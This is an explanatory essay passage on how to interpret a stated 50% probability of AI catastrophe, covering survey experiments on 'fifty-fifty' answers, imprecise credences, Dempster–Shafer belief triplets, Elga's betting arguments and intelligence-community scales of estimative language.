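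Some participants read a forecast that said only that the outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", some read only the range, such as 60 to 90%, and the rest read both. Everybody then used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability the analyst had in mind. The slider started at 0, so nobody could answer 50 by leaving it alone.

| Form of the forecast | Answered exactly 50 | Answered 49, 50 or 51 |
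|---|---|---|
| Words only | 23.3% | 37.2% |
| Words and range | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Range only | 2.6% | 5.8% |

Among people who read only the words, the median answer was at or very close to 50 for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the typical participant learned almost nothing from the forecast. When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered between 49 and 51, the medians for both words fell within NATO's ranges.

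Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the forecast was still on the screen when participants answered, and anyone who had read "60% to 90%" had to ignore it to say 50. Participants were also judging what the analyst meant, and they could be unsure of that without having any view on the civilians. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people interpret verbal forecasts than about how they report their own beliefs. But it does limit the earlier finding about response scales. Nearly a quarter of the words-only group chose exactly 50 even though they had a numeric slider, so a numeric scale may not be enough if people have only words to go on.

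Mandel and Irwin also asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that the analyst could have had in mind. People who said 50 gave narrower ranges than the others, averaging 27 points against 33, although Mandel and Irwin had expected them to be less certain and give wider ones. In the words-only group, a quarter of the people who said 50 gave the same number for the lowest and highest values, compared with under 4% of the others. About 11% of the whole group answered 50 (or within a point of it) with a range of zero. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people don't translate verbal probabilities into numbers. If so, asking for a range won't reliably show that a 50 means "I don't know", because some people with no number in mind will give the same number for both ends.

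The phrase "fifty-fifty" might not fully explain the answers of 50%. People who are unsure where to put an answer tend to choose somewhere near the middle of a scale, whatever the scale measures. Even without the answers around 50, the words-only group answered closer to the middle than the group that saw only ranges. Someone could choose the exact midpoint for the same reason, without thinking of the phrase. She would still not have a considered estimate of 50%, so the difference matters little when interpreting her answer.

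### Asking for a p(doom)

Most of the conditions that enlarge the blip are present when somebody asks a researcher "What's your p(doom)?"

| Condition | Effect on answers of 50 | Does a typical p(doom) question meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People have to come up with a number | More than with listed options (Fischhoff and De Bruin) or a visual scale (Bruine de Bruin and Carman) | Yes, in interviews and online; a survey can offer a scale |
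| The question is about a single case | More than for a population (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues) | Yes |
| People feel little control over the event | More (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues) | Mostly; the head of an AI company may feel otherwise |
| People are bad with numbers | More in Bruine de Bruin and colleagues; no clear difference in Mandel and Irwin | No, if the person is an AI researcher |

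The single case is the hardest of these to change. A doctor can ask about 100 patients instead of one, but humanity has only one future. An interviewer could ask how many of 100 civilisations in our position would survive building superintelligent AI, which might make people think in proportions. But nobody has observed any of the other 99, so people might still say "fifty" because they don't know. It would be easier to replace the open question with a printed scale, or to ask about several deadlines and see whether the answer changes.

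The people who have publicly given even odds on AI catastrophe only partly fit the pattern. Irving, Christiano and Mostaque all compared the risk to tossing a coin, the sort of phrase Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin have in mind. But Irving was writing an essay, not filling in a questionnaire that required a percentage. He could have written only that the main debates are unresolved, but he also gave a number. Christiano's 2023 figure of 46% was a sum of estimates for separate outcomes, and people don't use such a specific number to mean that they don't know.

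### Lay people and AI researchers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and many had probably never thought about the questions before. AI researchers use probabilities at work, and some have been thinking about catastrophe for years. If low numeracy and a lack of prior thought produce the blip, it should be much smaller among researchers. Expertise in the subject may help too. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, public health experts were asked in a 2005 survey how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%, even though such a spread would also have been a frightening one-off event.

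Researchers could tell that the teenagers' 50s were wrong because almost none of the teenagers died. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't suspect an answer of 50 just because it is high. They need to see that 50 is noticeably more common than 40 or 60, or that fewer people give it when the question changes.

Numeracy may protect people less than it seems, though. Mandel and Irwin gave participants a ten-question numeracy test, and those who answered 50 scored about as well as everyone else. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues thought experts' answers could need correcting too, and applied their method to judgements by specialists in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up contamination.

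In their 2012 study, Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that less numerate people answered "50%" more often because they more often didn't know the chances. On a question about health, numerate people may well know more because they can make better use of the statistics they come across. There are no such statistics for superintelligent AI. If an AI researcher knows as little about the chances as the least numerate participants knew about theirs, she can't make up for that with her skill with numbers. But that skill does give her other ways to say she doesn't know, such as refusing to name a figure or giving a wide range, as Leike did.

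## Fifty percent as a range or an absence of belief reported as one number

Jan Leike accepted "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as his estimate, and nobody made him narrow it down. If somebody had insisted on a single figure, the obvious choice would have been 50%, the middle of the range. He would then have seemed to agree with Irving, although he hadn't said that catastrophe was as likely as not.

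On the usual Bayesian view, a person has exactly one probability for each claim. The alternative is an imprecise credence, a belief state that philosophers represent with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee in the person's head. Each member has an exact credence in every claim, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. If the members put AI catastrophe at 5%, 40% and 95%, she thinks it is more likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100, but has no opinion on whether it is more likely than heads on a fair coin, on which they disagree.

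The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley are among the best-known defenders of imprecise credences. They accept that people are often too muddled to have exact credences, but their main claim is that evidence can be too thin or unspecific to justify one, however clever the person is. Levi distinguished lacking the evidence for a precise credence from having one and being bad at introspecting it. Christiano's estimates, which might be 33% one day and 66% the next, could come from poor introspection. If so, he might get closer to his real credence by thinking harder about what he already believes. If the evidence is too thin, thinking harder won't help, and any exact number would be made up.

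### Telling a range from a credence of 50%

The choice between an AI ticket and an urn ticket can distinguish these states. Someone with a credence of 50% switches from the AI ticket to the urn ticket at 50 red balls. Someone whose range is 5% to 95% prefers the AI ticket when there are fewer than 5 red balls and the urn ticket when there are more than 95. In between, she has no preference.

This differs from finding the tickets equally good. If she did, adding a dollar to either prize would make her prefer that ticket. With 50 red balls and a range of 5% to 95%, an extra dollar on the AI ticket doesn't have this effect, because the committee member at 5% still much prefers the urn. She would also pay up to $50 for an AI ticket worth $1,000 and sell one for $950 or more, but at $500 she might refuse to do either. A person with a precise credence can't refuse both, because at any price she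 finds at least one of buying and selling acceptable. Defenders of ranges think that real suspension of judgement includes being free to refuse both.

The range itself gives her no reason to choose its middle. She could give each committee member a weight and take the average, but then she would have an ordinary credence. The middle also depends on how she calculates it. Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" has a midpoint of 27.5%, but the odds are 1 to 19 at one end and 1 to 1 at the other, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of about 19%. Both methods give 50% for any range symmetrical around 50%, including 5% to 95%, Leike's range, Hinton's "more than 1% and less than 99%", and 49% to 51%.

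In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people seem to act on a range. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. The same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but they make sense if people put red at exactly 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

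Some economists instead think people prefer known odds because they suspect that whoever is offering the bet knows more than they do. Some later experiments also found this preference less often than the early ones did. Fox and Ülkümen also describe an experiment by Fox and Amos Tversky in which separate groups priced a bet on either an urn with known contents or one with unknown contents, but not both. The preference for known odds shrank or disappeared. People may therefore pay little attention to their ignorance until they compare the bet with one they understand better. An interviewer who asks only for a p(doom) doesn't give them that comparison.

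### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Somebody can also arrive at 50% without starting from a symmetrical range. In the online post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, the writer says they usually give a p(doom) of 50%, although every future they can imagine ends badly if AI development continues. The 50% allows for things they don't know or haven't considered. They worry that people will take it to mean things work out half the time. A reader suggested the term "Knightian uncertainty", which means uncertainty where the odds are unknown, and the writer agreed.

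As an overall probability, 50% is probably too low for this writer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the writer's reasoning is right, in which case catastrophe is certain, and that the chance of catastrophe is *q* if the reasoning is wrong. The total is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *q*

which equals 50% only if *q* is zero, so that everything the writer has overlooked turns out to be good news. If *q* is 50%, the total is 75%. The writer's range is really 50% to 100%, and they are reporting its lower end.

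In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests two terms that suit this case. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief, with a capital B, is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

He explains them with the example of a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She knows of only one star, so her Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. She knows that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three sides she hasn't seen.

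To give a probability, she has to assume something about those sides. Lohn suggests 1/3, since a third of the sides she has seen have stars. She could also treat each unseen side as equally likely to be starred or blank, which gives

1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12

or about 42%. The die hasn't told her which assumption is right.

Lohn records such a state as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*, so the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates probability as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. The table applies this to three people who might all say 50%, and to the writer of the post. Its last two columns show the results if half or a tenth of each person's ignorance is counted toward catastrophe instead.

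| State of evidence | Belief | Plausibility | *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*) | Half of the ignorance | A tenth of the ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5, 0] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] | 0.001 | 0.999 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | no answer | 50% | 10% |
| [0.5, 0, 0.5], the writer of the post | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 55% |

A person at [0.5, 0.5, 0] is like the player who had counted three red faces on the die. A person at [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] has only two small pieces of evidence, which happen to balance. Her 50% has almost no resilience, since one more piece of the same size against catastrophe would lower it to 33%.

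At [0, 0, 1] she has no evidence, and Lohn's formula becomes zero divided by zero. If she still says 50%, she must have added a prior, which is an assumption about how likely catastrophe is before she sees any evidence. With a prior of 10%, she would have said 10% with the same lack of evidence.

The formula also fails for the writer of the post. They have no evidence against catastrophe, so it gives 100%, which is plainly not what they mean. Their 50% makes more sense as a Belief. Lohn suspects that experts also sometimes use the language of probability when they mean how strong the case is.

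Barack Obama's description of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound has the same ambiguity. Fox and Ülkümen quote him as calling it "a 55/45 situation" and saying that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. That number could come from strong evidence on both sides, as in [0.55, 0.45, 0], or from weak evidence, as in [0.055, 0.045, 0.9].

To tell whether a stated 50% reflects a range or an absence of belief, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have. A researcher who says 50% and thinks she has a tenth of that information is at [0.05, 0.05, 0.9], or 0.05 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.9 uncertainty. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

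The answers could change what a disagreement appears to be about. In a forecasting study that Lohn discusses, a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He points out that both groups could have the same Belief in extinction if their triplets were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] respectively. They would then disagree only about how good the case against extinction is. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons make equal Beliefs unlikely.

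The 0.001 is itself a guess, because no one can count the evidence about AI the way they can count the sides of a die. Lohn admits this, and adds that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He also warns against treating Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, because that can fail when conflicting evidence from different experts is combined. But an interviewer doesn't need exact triplets, because a researcher who can't choose between 0.05 and 0.1 can still say whether she has a lot of evidence on both sides or hardly any on either.

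### Does knowing nothing justify 50%?

The usual defence of 50% for someone with no evidence is the principle of indifference: if she has no more reason to expect one possibility than another, she should give them equal probabilities. With two possibilities, each gets 50%.

Fifty percent is sometimes clearly the right answer even for someone with almost no evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, but everyone should be very close to 50%, because even and odd numbers alternate and nothing favours either. He contrasts this with a case where a stranger stops you in the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are again two possibilities,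 toothpaste or something else, but they aren't alike in the way that odd and even are.

AI catastrophe is like the bag in that the possible outcomes don't come divided into equally likely cases, and the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide them.

| Possibilities on the list | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction; no extinction | 50% | at least 50% |
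| Doom; no doom | at most 50% | 50% |
| Extinction; disempowerment; neither | 33% | 67% |
| Extinction; disempowerment; stagnation; flourishing | 25% | 50% |
| Extinction; disempowerment; stagnation; slow progress; flourishing | 20% | 40% |

Here doom means either extinction or permanent disempowerment. Giving the four listed outcomes equal weight brings the probability of doom back to 50%, but only because two of the four count as doom. Someone who also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe gets 75% from the same list.

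Choosing a finer or more natural list doesn't always help. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, shows that the problem also arises with quantities. Suppose a person knows only that AI systems will take over between 1 and 100 years from now. If she treats every date as equally likely, the chance of a takeover within 10 years is 9/99, or about 9%. But she could also use speed, defined as 1 divided by the number of years, which lies between 0.01 and 1. If she treats every speed as equally likely, the chance of a takeover within 10 years is 0.9/0.99, or about 91%. Time and speed describe the same thing, and she knows no more about one than the other.

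A defender of indifference can reply that some divisions are better than others and that a sensible person picks one that reflects what she knows. This is reasonable, but her 50% then depends on that knowledge, and she should be able to say what it is.

Ranges avoid the problem. A person who knows nothing can give a range of 0 to 100% to each of extinction, disempowerment and neither. Her ranges represent a set of probability assignments, and within each assignment the three probabilities add up to 100%, so she doesn't contradict herself.

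How the possibilities are divided also affects the estimates of people who have never heard of the principle. In a 2003 paper, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. The event is the same, but the first wording pulled people's estimates towards 1/2 and the second towards 1/7. Fox and Ülkümen call the even split between possibilities the ignorance prior, and report from later experiments that its pull gets stronger as people rate their own knowledge lower.

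Suppose a researcher's evidence points to a p(doom) of 10%, and she goes halfway from there to the ignorance prior. She says 30% when asked "doom or no doom?" and 17.5% when asked about one bad outcome on a list of four. She reaches exactly 50% on the two-way question only if she ignores her evidence. The phrase "fifty-fifty" can take someone straight to 50, whereas the pull toward the ignorance prior would raise a low estimate without producing a blip at 50. An interviewer could detect this pull by offering a longer list of outcomes.

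### White's coin

Joyce's argument for ranges, like the case for resilience, starts from a fair coin and a mystery coin. He thinks giving heads 50% on both hides the difference between the balance of the evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). He advises a person with ambiguous or incomplete evidence "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". In his view, she should give heads exactly 50% on the fair coin and a range of 0 to 100% on the mystery coin.

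Bayesians reply that resilience already captures the difference. Resilience explains how she will learn, but it gives her no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin, as many people do. Joyce's view can make sense of that preference. But the width of a range doesn't necessarily measure how little evidence someone has. A researcher who is undecided about AI might have an equally wide range whether she has little evidence or a lot of conflicting evidence.

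Roger White, a philosopher who defends the principle of indifference, devised a puzzle for Joyce's view. Applied to AI, it needs an oracle who knows the future. The oracle takes a fair coin, writes the true one of these sentences on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and hides which side is heads:

- "AI will cause a catastrophe."
- "AI will not cause a catastrophe."

Before the toss, everyone should have a 50% credence in heads. The coin lands showing "AI will cause a catastrophe". If that sentence is true, the coin landed heads, and if it is false, tails. A person's credence in heads now has to match her credence in catastrophe, so someone whose range for catastrophe is 5% to 95% must have the same range for heads. She would have ended up with that range even if the other sentence had come up.

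Philosophers call this widening dilation. White thinks it is absurd, because a person who has no idea whether a sentence is true can't learn anything about a fair coin from seeing that sentence. That person should stay at 50% on heads, and since heads and catastrophe are now either both true or both false, should be at 50% on catastrophe too. If this works, it gives somebody with no evidence a reason to be at exactly 50%.

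The argument assumes that the sentence tells her nothing about the coin, which is true only if she was already at 50% on catastrophe. A person at 10% would see "AI will cause a catastrophe", conclude that she was probably looking at the false side, and lower her credence in heads to 10%, which isn't absurd. The argument also leads to inconsistent credences. If the oracle played the game separately with sentences about extinction, disempowerment and neither, someone who knew nothing about any of them would end up at 50% on each, for a total of 150%. White can answer that the person isn't equally ignorant about extinction and its opposite, because the opposite covers two outcomes, but this brings back the question of how to divide the future into outcomes.

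Topey raises a harder objection to dismiss in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, which combines the coin puzzle with a rule that people should already hold the credence they expect to have later. Before the toss, a person with a range knows that her credence in heads will be 5% to 95% whichever sentence appears, so the rule seems to require that range now, even though she knows the coin is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of ranges must either find a good reason to reject the rule or accept precise credences in this case.

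Their best reply is that every member of the committee obeys the rule. A member at 20% on catastrophe will be at 20% on heads if "will" appears and at 80% if "will not" appears. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 50%, which is where that member started on heads. The two final states also differ, even though their ranges are the same, because the members who doubt heads in one are confident of it in the other. This removes the contradiction, but dilation still means that a person with a range can expect a free observation to leave her more undecided than before, whereas a precise Bayesian never expects free information to make her choose worse.

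A more practical problem with the widest range is that evidence can't narrow it. If someone's range for catastrophe is 0 to 100%, her committee includes members who are certain it will happen, members who are certain it won't, and members everywhere in between. Evidence can't move the certain members, and when it moves the others, there are always some who started close enough to 0 or 100% to fill the gap. Likewise, ten heads in a row would teach her nothing about the mystery coin, though they moved the Bayesian from 50% to 92%.

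Evidence can move even a slightly narrower range. If a person at 5% to 95% finds evidence that is nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, her range moves to about 32% to 99%. Walley accepted that a person who starts from complete ignorance can't learn from evidence, and he recommended ranges that fall just short of it. Lohn's [0, 0, 1] can change, because combining it with new evidence under his rules leaves the new evidence unchanged. But on the committee picture, an AI researcher who says that she has no idea, and also that next year's experiments could change her mind, can't be at 0 to 100%.

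### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that ranges fail when people have to act on them. Suppose somebody offers a woman two bets, one straight after the other, and tells her about both in advance:

- Bet A costs her $10 if AI takes over and wins her $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins her $15 if AI takes over and costs her $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. Elga therefore thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both. (He assumes that she cares only about money and values a dollar equally in either case. His own example is rain.)

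Anyone with a precise credence *p* passes the test. She expects 15 − 25*p* dollars from Bet A, so she takes it if *p* is below 60%. She expects 25*p* − 10 from Bet B, so she takes it if *p* is above 40%. Every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions. But for someone whose credence is a range from 5% to 95%, the expected value of each bet runs from a loss of $8.75 to a gain of $13.75. It seems permissible for her to refuse A, and then equally permissible to refuse B, even though taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

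She could avoid this by always betting according to the middle of her range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If her range is 10% to 80%, she will pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100. But if her evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is surely also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45. The same objection applies to the idea that a researcher's 50% is "only" a midpoint. If the researcher plans, bets and argues at 50% whenever she needs a number, the rest of her range seems to make no difference.

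The midpoint rule turned out to be worse than Elga had realised. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that people who follow it can bet in ways that no precise credence would allow. Suppose a woman knows only that extinction, disempowerment and neither of these each have at least a 5% chance. Her range for each outcome is then 5% to 90%, with a midpoint of 47.5%. If she is offered three tickets one at a time, each paying $1,000 if a different outcome happens, the rule has her pay $475 for each. Only one ticket can win, so she spends $1,425 to get $1,000 back. The midpoint of a range therefore needn't behave like a credence, and asking about three outcomes instead of two can reveal this.

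Elga also considers rules under which refusing Bet A affects what she may do about Bet B. One rule says that refusing A should narrow her range, so that B becomes attractive. The same rule would require a man who was undecided about the weather to become confident of rain just because he had put on a raincoat. Another rule says that she should plan to take B once she has refused A. Elga objects that B offers her the same money whether or not she was offered A earlier, and money is all she cares about.

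Elga had to give up part of the argument because Chandler, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that a very cautious rule passes the test. Suppose she judges every option by the lowest value any member of her committee gives it. She can foresee that if she takes A she will also take B, because the pair guarantees her $5, and that if she refuses A she will also refuse B. So she takes A. Elga accepted this in the errata, but noted that people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant.

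Bradley and Steele (2014) reject his premise in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*. They argue that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that a rule is acceptable if it permits but doesn't require her to refuse both bets. They also doubt that problems with her decisions could show that her belief is faulty. People who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but this doesn't prove that one career is better.

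The dispute continues, and it matters a lot to some people. In July 2026 someone reposted Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under its original title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. They said that because they agreed with Elga, they weren't worried by an argument that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action over another. That argument requires probability ranges so wide that they don't favor any choice.

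Elga's conclusion has limited bearing on what a stated 50% expresses, because he argues about what perfectly rational people would believe and explicitly sets aside the limits of real minds. If he is right, Leike *ought* to have a precise credence, but it doesn't follow that he has one, or that he would be reporting it if he said 50%.

### Scoring a range

Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a precise credence can expect the best score by reporting it. A score that did the same for ranges, such as 5% to 95%, would give people a reason to report them, but the obvious candidates all fail.

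If the judges score the midpoint, she gets a penalty of 0.25 whether she reports her range or says 50%, so she gains nothing by being open. If they score whichever number in the range is closest to the truth, everybody will report 0 to 100% and get a perfect score. If they score the number furthest from the truth, her honest range gets a penalty of about 0.90, which she can cut to 0.25 by saying 50%.

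Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can extend the Brier score's guarantee to ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) point out in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that this is especially awkward for Joyce, who also holds that credences are rational because of how close they come to the truth. They argue that he can't keep both views. Philosophers have since proposed weaker guarantees, but forecasting contests that use the Brier score require a single number, so they don't record a forecaster's range.

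Asking for both a best guess and a range would preserve the range that a single number leaves out. In *Vague credence*, Lyon (2017) treats a precise probability and a range as descriptions of two aspects of the same vague belief, and presents experimental results suggesting that using both can make combined estimates more accurate. A researcher whose range is 10% to 90%, like Leike's, could have a best guess of 20%, and she would misreport it if she gave the midpoint, 50%.

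## Fifty percent as a message to an audience

A forecaster in a contest who thinks an event has a 20% chance but reports 50% can expect a worse score than if they had reported 20%. Nobody will score a magazine essay about human extinction, so the writer can choose a number for its effect on readers. If readers would see 10% as a risk governments can tolerate and dismiss 99% as extreme, 50% may be the most useful figure to print.

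In philosophy, a speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, warning or taking a side. "The ice is thin" describes the ice, but people mostly say it to stop somebody from walking on it. A public p(doom) could be a warning of the same kind, in which case asking how the speaker calculated it overlooks its purpose.

Harford lists several uses for forecasts besides predicting. People make small talk with them, for example about whether Arsenal will win the Champions League. They also use them to attract attention or build a reputation, like the early economic forecaster Roger Babson, who heavily advertised his successful forecasts. Harford also retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about King Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first asked him to predict the date of his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three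 days before the king. He presumably had no evidence for this precise forecast, but it saved his life.

Forecasts can help people make decisions too, but Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures does. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. They could have forecast total demand exactly and still missed the move to laptops.

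### What a vague 50% still conveys

People who worry about AI also disagree about whether "What's your p(doom)?" is a useful question. In an online argument in 2026, one critic compared answering it to telling your wife that you see an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She may decide you aren't committed and answer with 14%, which worries you in turn, so the forecast makes divorce more likely. In the same way, when the head of an AI company predicts that nobody will slow down, rivals learn that this company doesn't intend to.

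The critic also complained that people treat "40%" as a clear statement even though they mean different things by "doom." Someone replied that 50% is an alarming number even if everyone defines doom differently, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague. The critic answered that at least nobody mistakes "I'm worried" for a precise claim.

The host of the podcast Doom Debates, who regularly asks guests for their p(doom), made a more modest case for asking. The host thinks an answer may give only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or a no, because it shows whether a guest is somewhere between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. When Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and the host thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. Another participant had noticed that many safety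 researchers are cheerful in conversation and call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might, so people learn how bad these researchers think things are only by asking for a number.

This is a good reason to ask the question, but it makes the number less useful. If 50% only means "I'm in the worried range", then 20% and 80% mean the same thing, and nobody should use the 50 in a calculation.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls this way of talking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds utterly foreign to most people. Christiano avoided it in a statement that Axios quotes. He wrote that unless alignment methods improve first, "I expect we will permanently lose control" of any superintelligence people build, and that "most people could die" as a result. This is easy to understand, but one reader may take "could" to mean 5% and another 60%.

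### Kent and the "serious possibility"

American intelligence analysts discovered the same problem in 1951. That March, they reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

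Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) tells this story and proposes five standard phrases. "Almost certain" means about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. Each phrase covers a range, which for "chances about even" is about 40% to 60%. Kent's own estimate of 65% would have been "probable".

He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious". He treated "could" as a synonym and wanted "we expect" to mean roughly "probable". Read by these rules, Christiano puts the chance of losing control at about 75% if superintelligence arrives without better alignment, but he gives no odds on most people dying as a result.

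Kent meant "possible" for somebody who has no estimate but thinks the danger deserves attention. He admitted that people also use the word for low odds, anywhere below 40, 30 or 20%. If a researcher with no estimate says that AI catastrophe is possible, her audience may think she means it is unlikely. If she says "fifty-fifty", they'll pay attention, but they'll also think she has an estimate.

She may not be free to decline the question either. Kent wrote that analysts weren't allowed to call something impossible to estimate. Their superiors would ask "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?", or would flatter them by saying that other people knew far less. Military attachés, however, could grade the content of their reports from 1 for "confirmed" to 5 for "probably false", or give it a separate grade, 6, for "cannot be judged". Interviewers who ask for a p(doom) seldom offer that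 last option.

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to adopt the scheme in full. He called his opponents "poets" but admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully analysts wrote. A CIA survey on 41 expressions of probability partly supports that argument. Respondents agreed fairly well about "likely" and "probable" but not about "possible", and policy offices consistently read lower probabilities into the phrases than intelligence analysts did. A researcher who wants officials to hear 50% therefore has a good reason to give the number.

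### How current standards treat 50%

Several institutions now have official scales of estimative language, meaning standardised words for likelihood. They treat 50% quite differently.

| Scale | Term that covers 50% | Range | How authors report the strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | chances about even | 40–60% | no separate measure |
| US intelligence, 2015 | roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | a confidence level, in a separate sentence |
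| UK intelligence, 2025 | none | – | a high, moderate or low confidence rating |
| IPCC, 2010 | about as likely as not | 33–66% | evidence, agreement and five levels of confidence |

The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The scale's band for even odds is half as wide as Kent's, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 42% chance has to call it "unlikely".

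The British scale has a gap in the middle. In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "realistic possibility" runs from about 40% to just under 50%, and "likely" starts at about 55%. The British government, for which Irving used to work, therefore has no standard term for his estimate. An analyst could report it using another phrase, but the government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* would require an explanation of that phrase. Christiano's 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future counts as a "realistic possibility".

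The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives "about as likely as not" the widest band and has the strictest rule about using it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors not to use the phrase to express a lack of knowledge. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, authors should say so without giving a likelihood. They should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

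Under this rule, a report on AI catastrophe would probably have to stop at "limited evidence, low agreement". Nobody could then mistake ignorance for an estimate of 50%. But Irving and somebody who put the risk at 0.1% could both agree with all of that report, so a government would learn nothing about how worried either of them was. The IPCC's scheme has also proved hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of the panel's later reports, notes that critics found authors using the scheme inconsistently and thought the differences between its scales were unclear.

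### Likelihood and confidence

On most of these scales, likelihood describes the event and confidence describes the basis for the estimate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) calls doubt about the event direct uncertainty and doubt about the basis indirect uncertainty. Suppose you toss a coin and cover it before anyone looks. You can express your direct uncertainty about whether it shows heads as 1/2. But if the person who gave you the coin might be a trickster, it could have two heads, and your doubt about that is indirect.

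Analysts report likelihood and confidence separately because readers use them for different purposes, though they could in principle combine them into one number, as a Bayesian would. Likelihood helps a reader decide what to do if she has to act today, while confidence helps her decide how much to rely on the estimate and whether to look for more evidence first. British analysts base their confidence rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

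Probability and confidence aren't fully independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this judgement. But she can't sensibly write that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade and that she has low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. A reader who sees "95%" can therefore infer that the analyst thinks she has strong evidence, whereas "50%" is compatible with any level of confidence.

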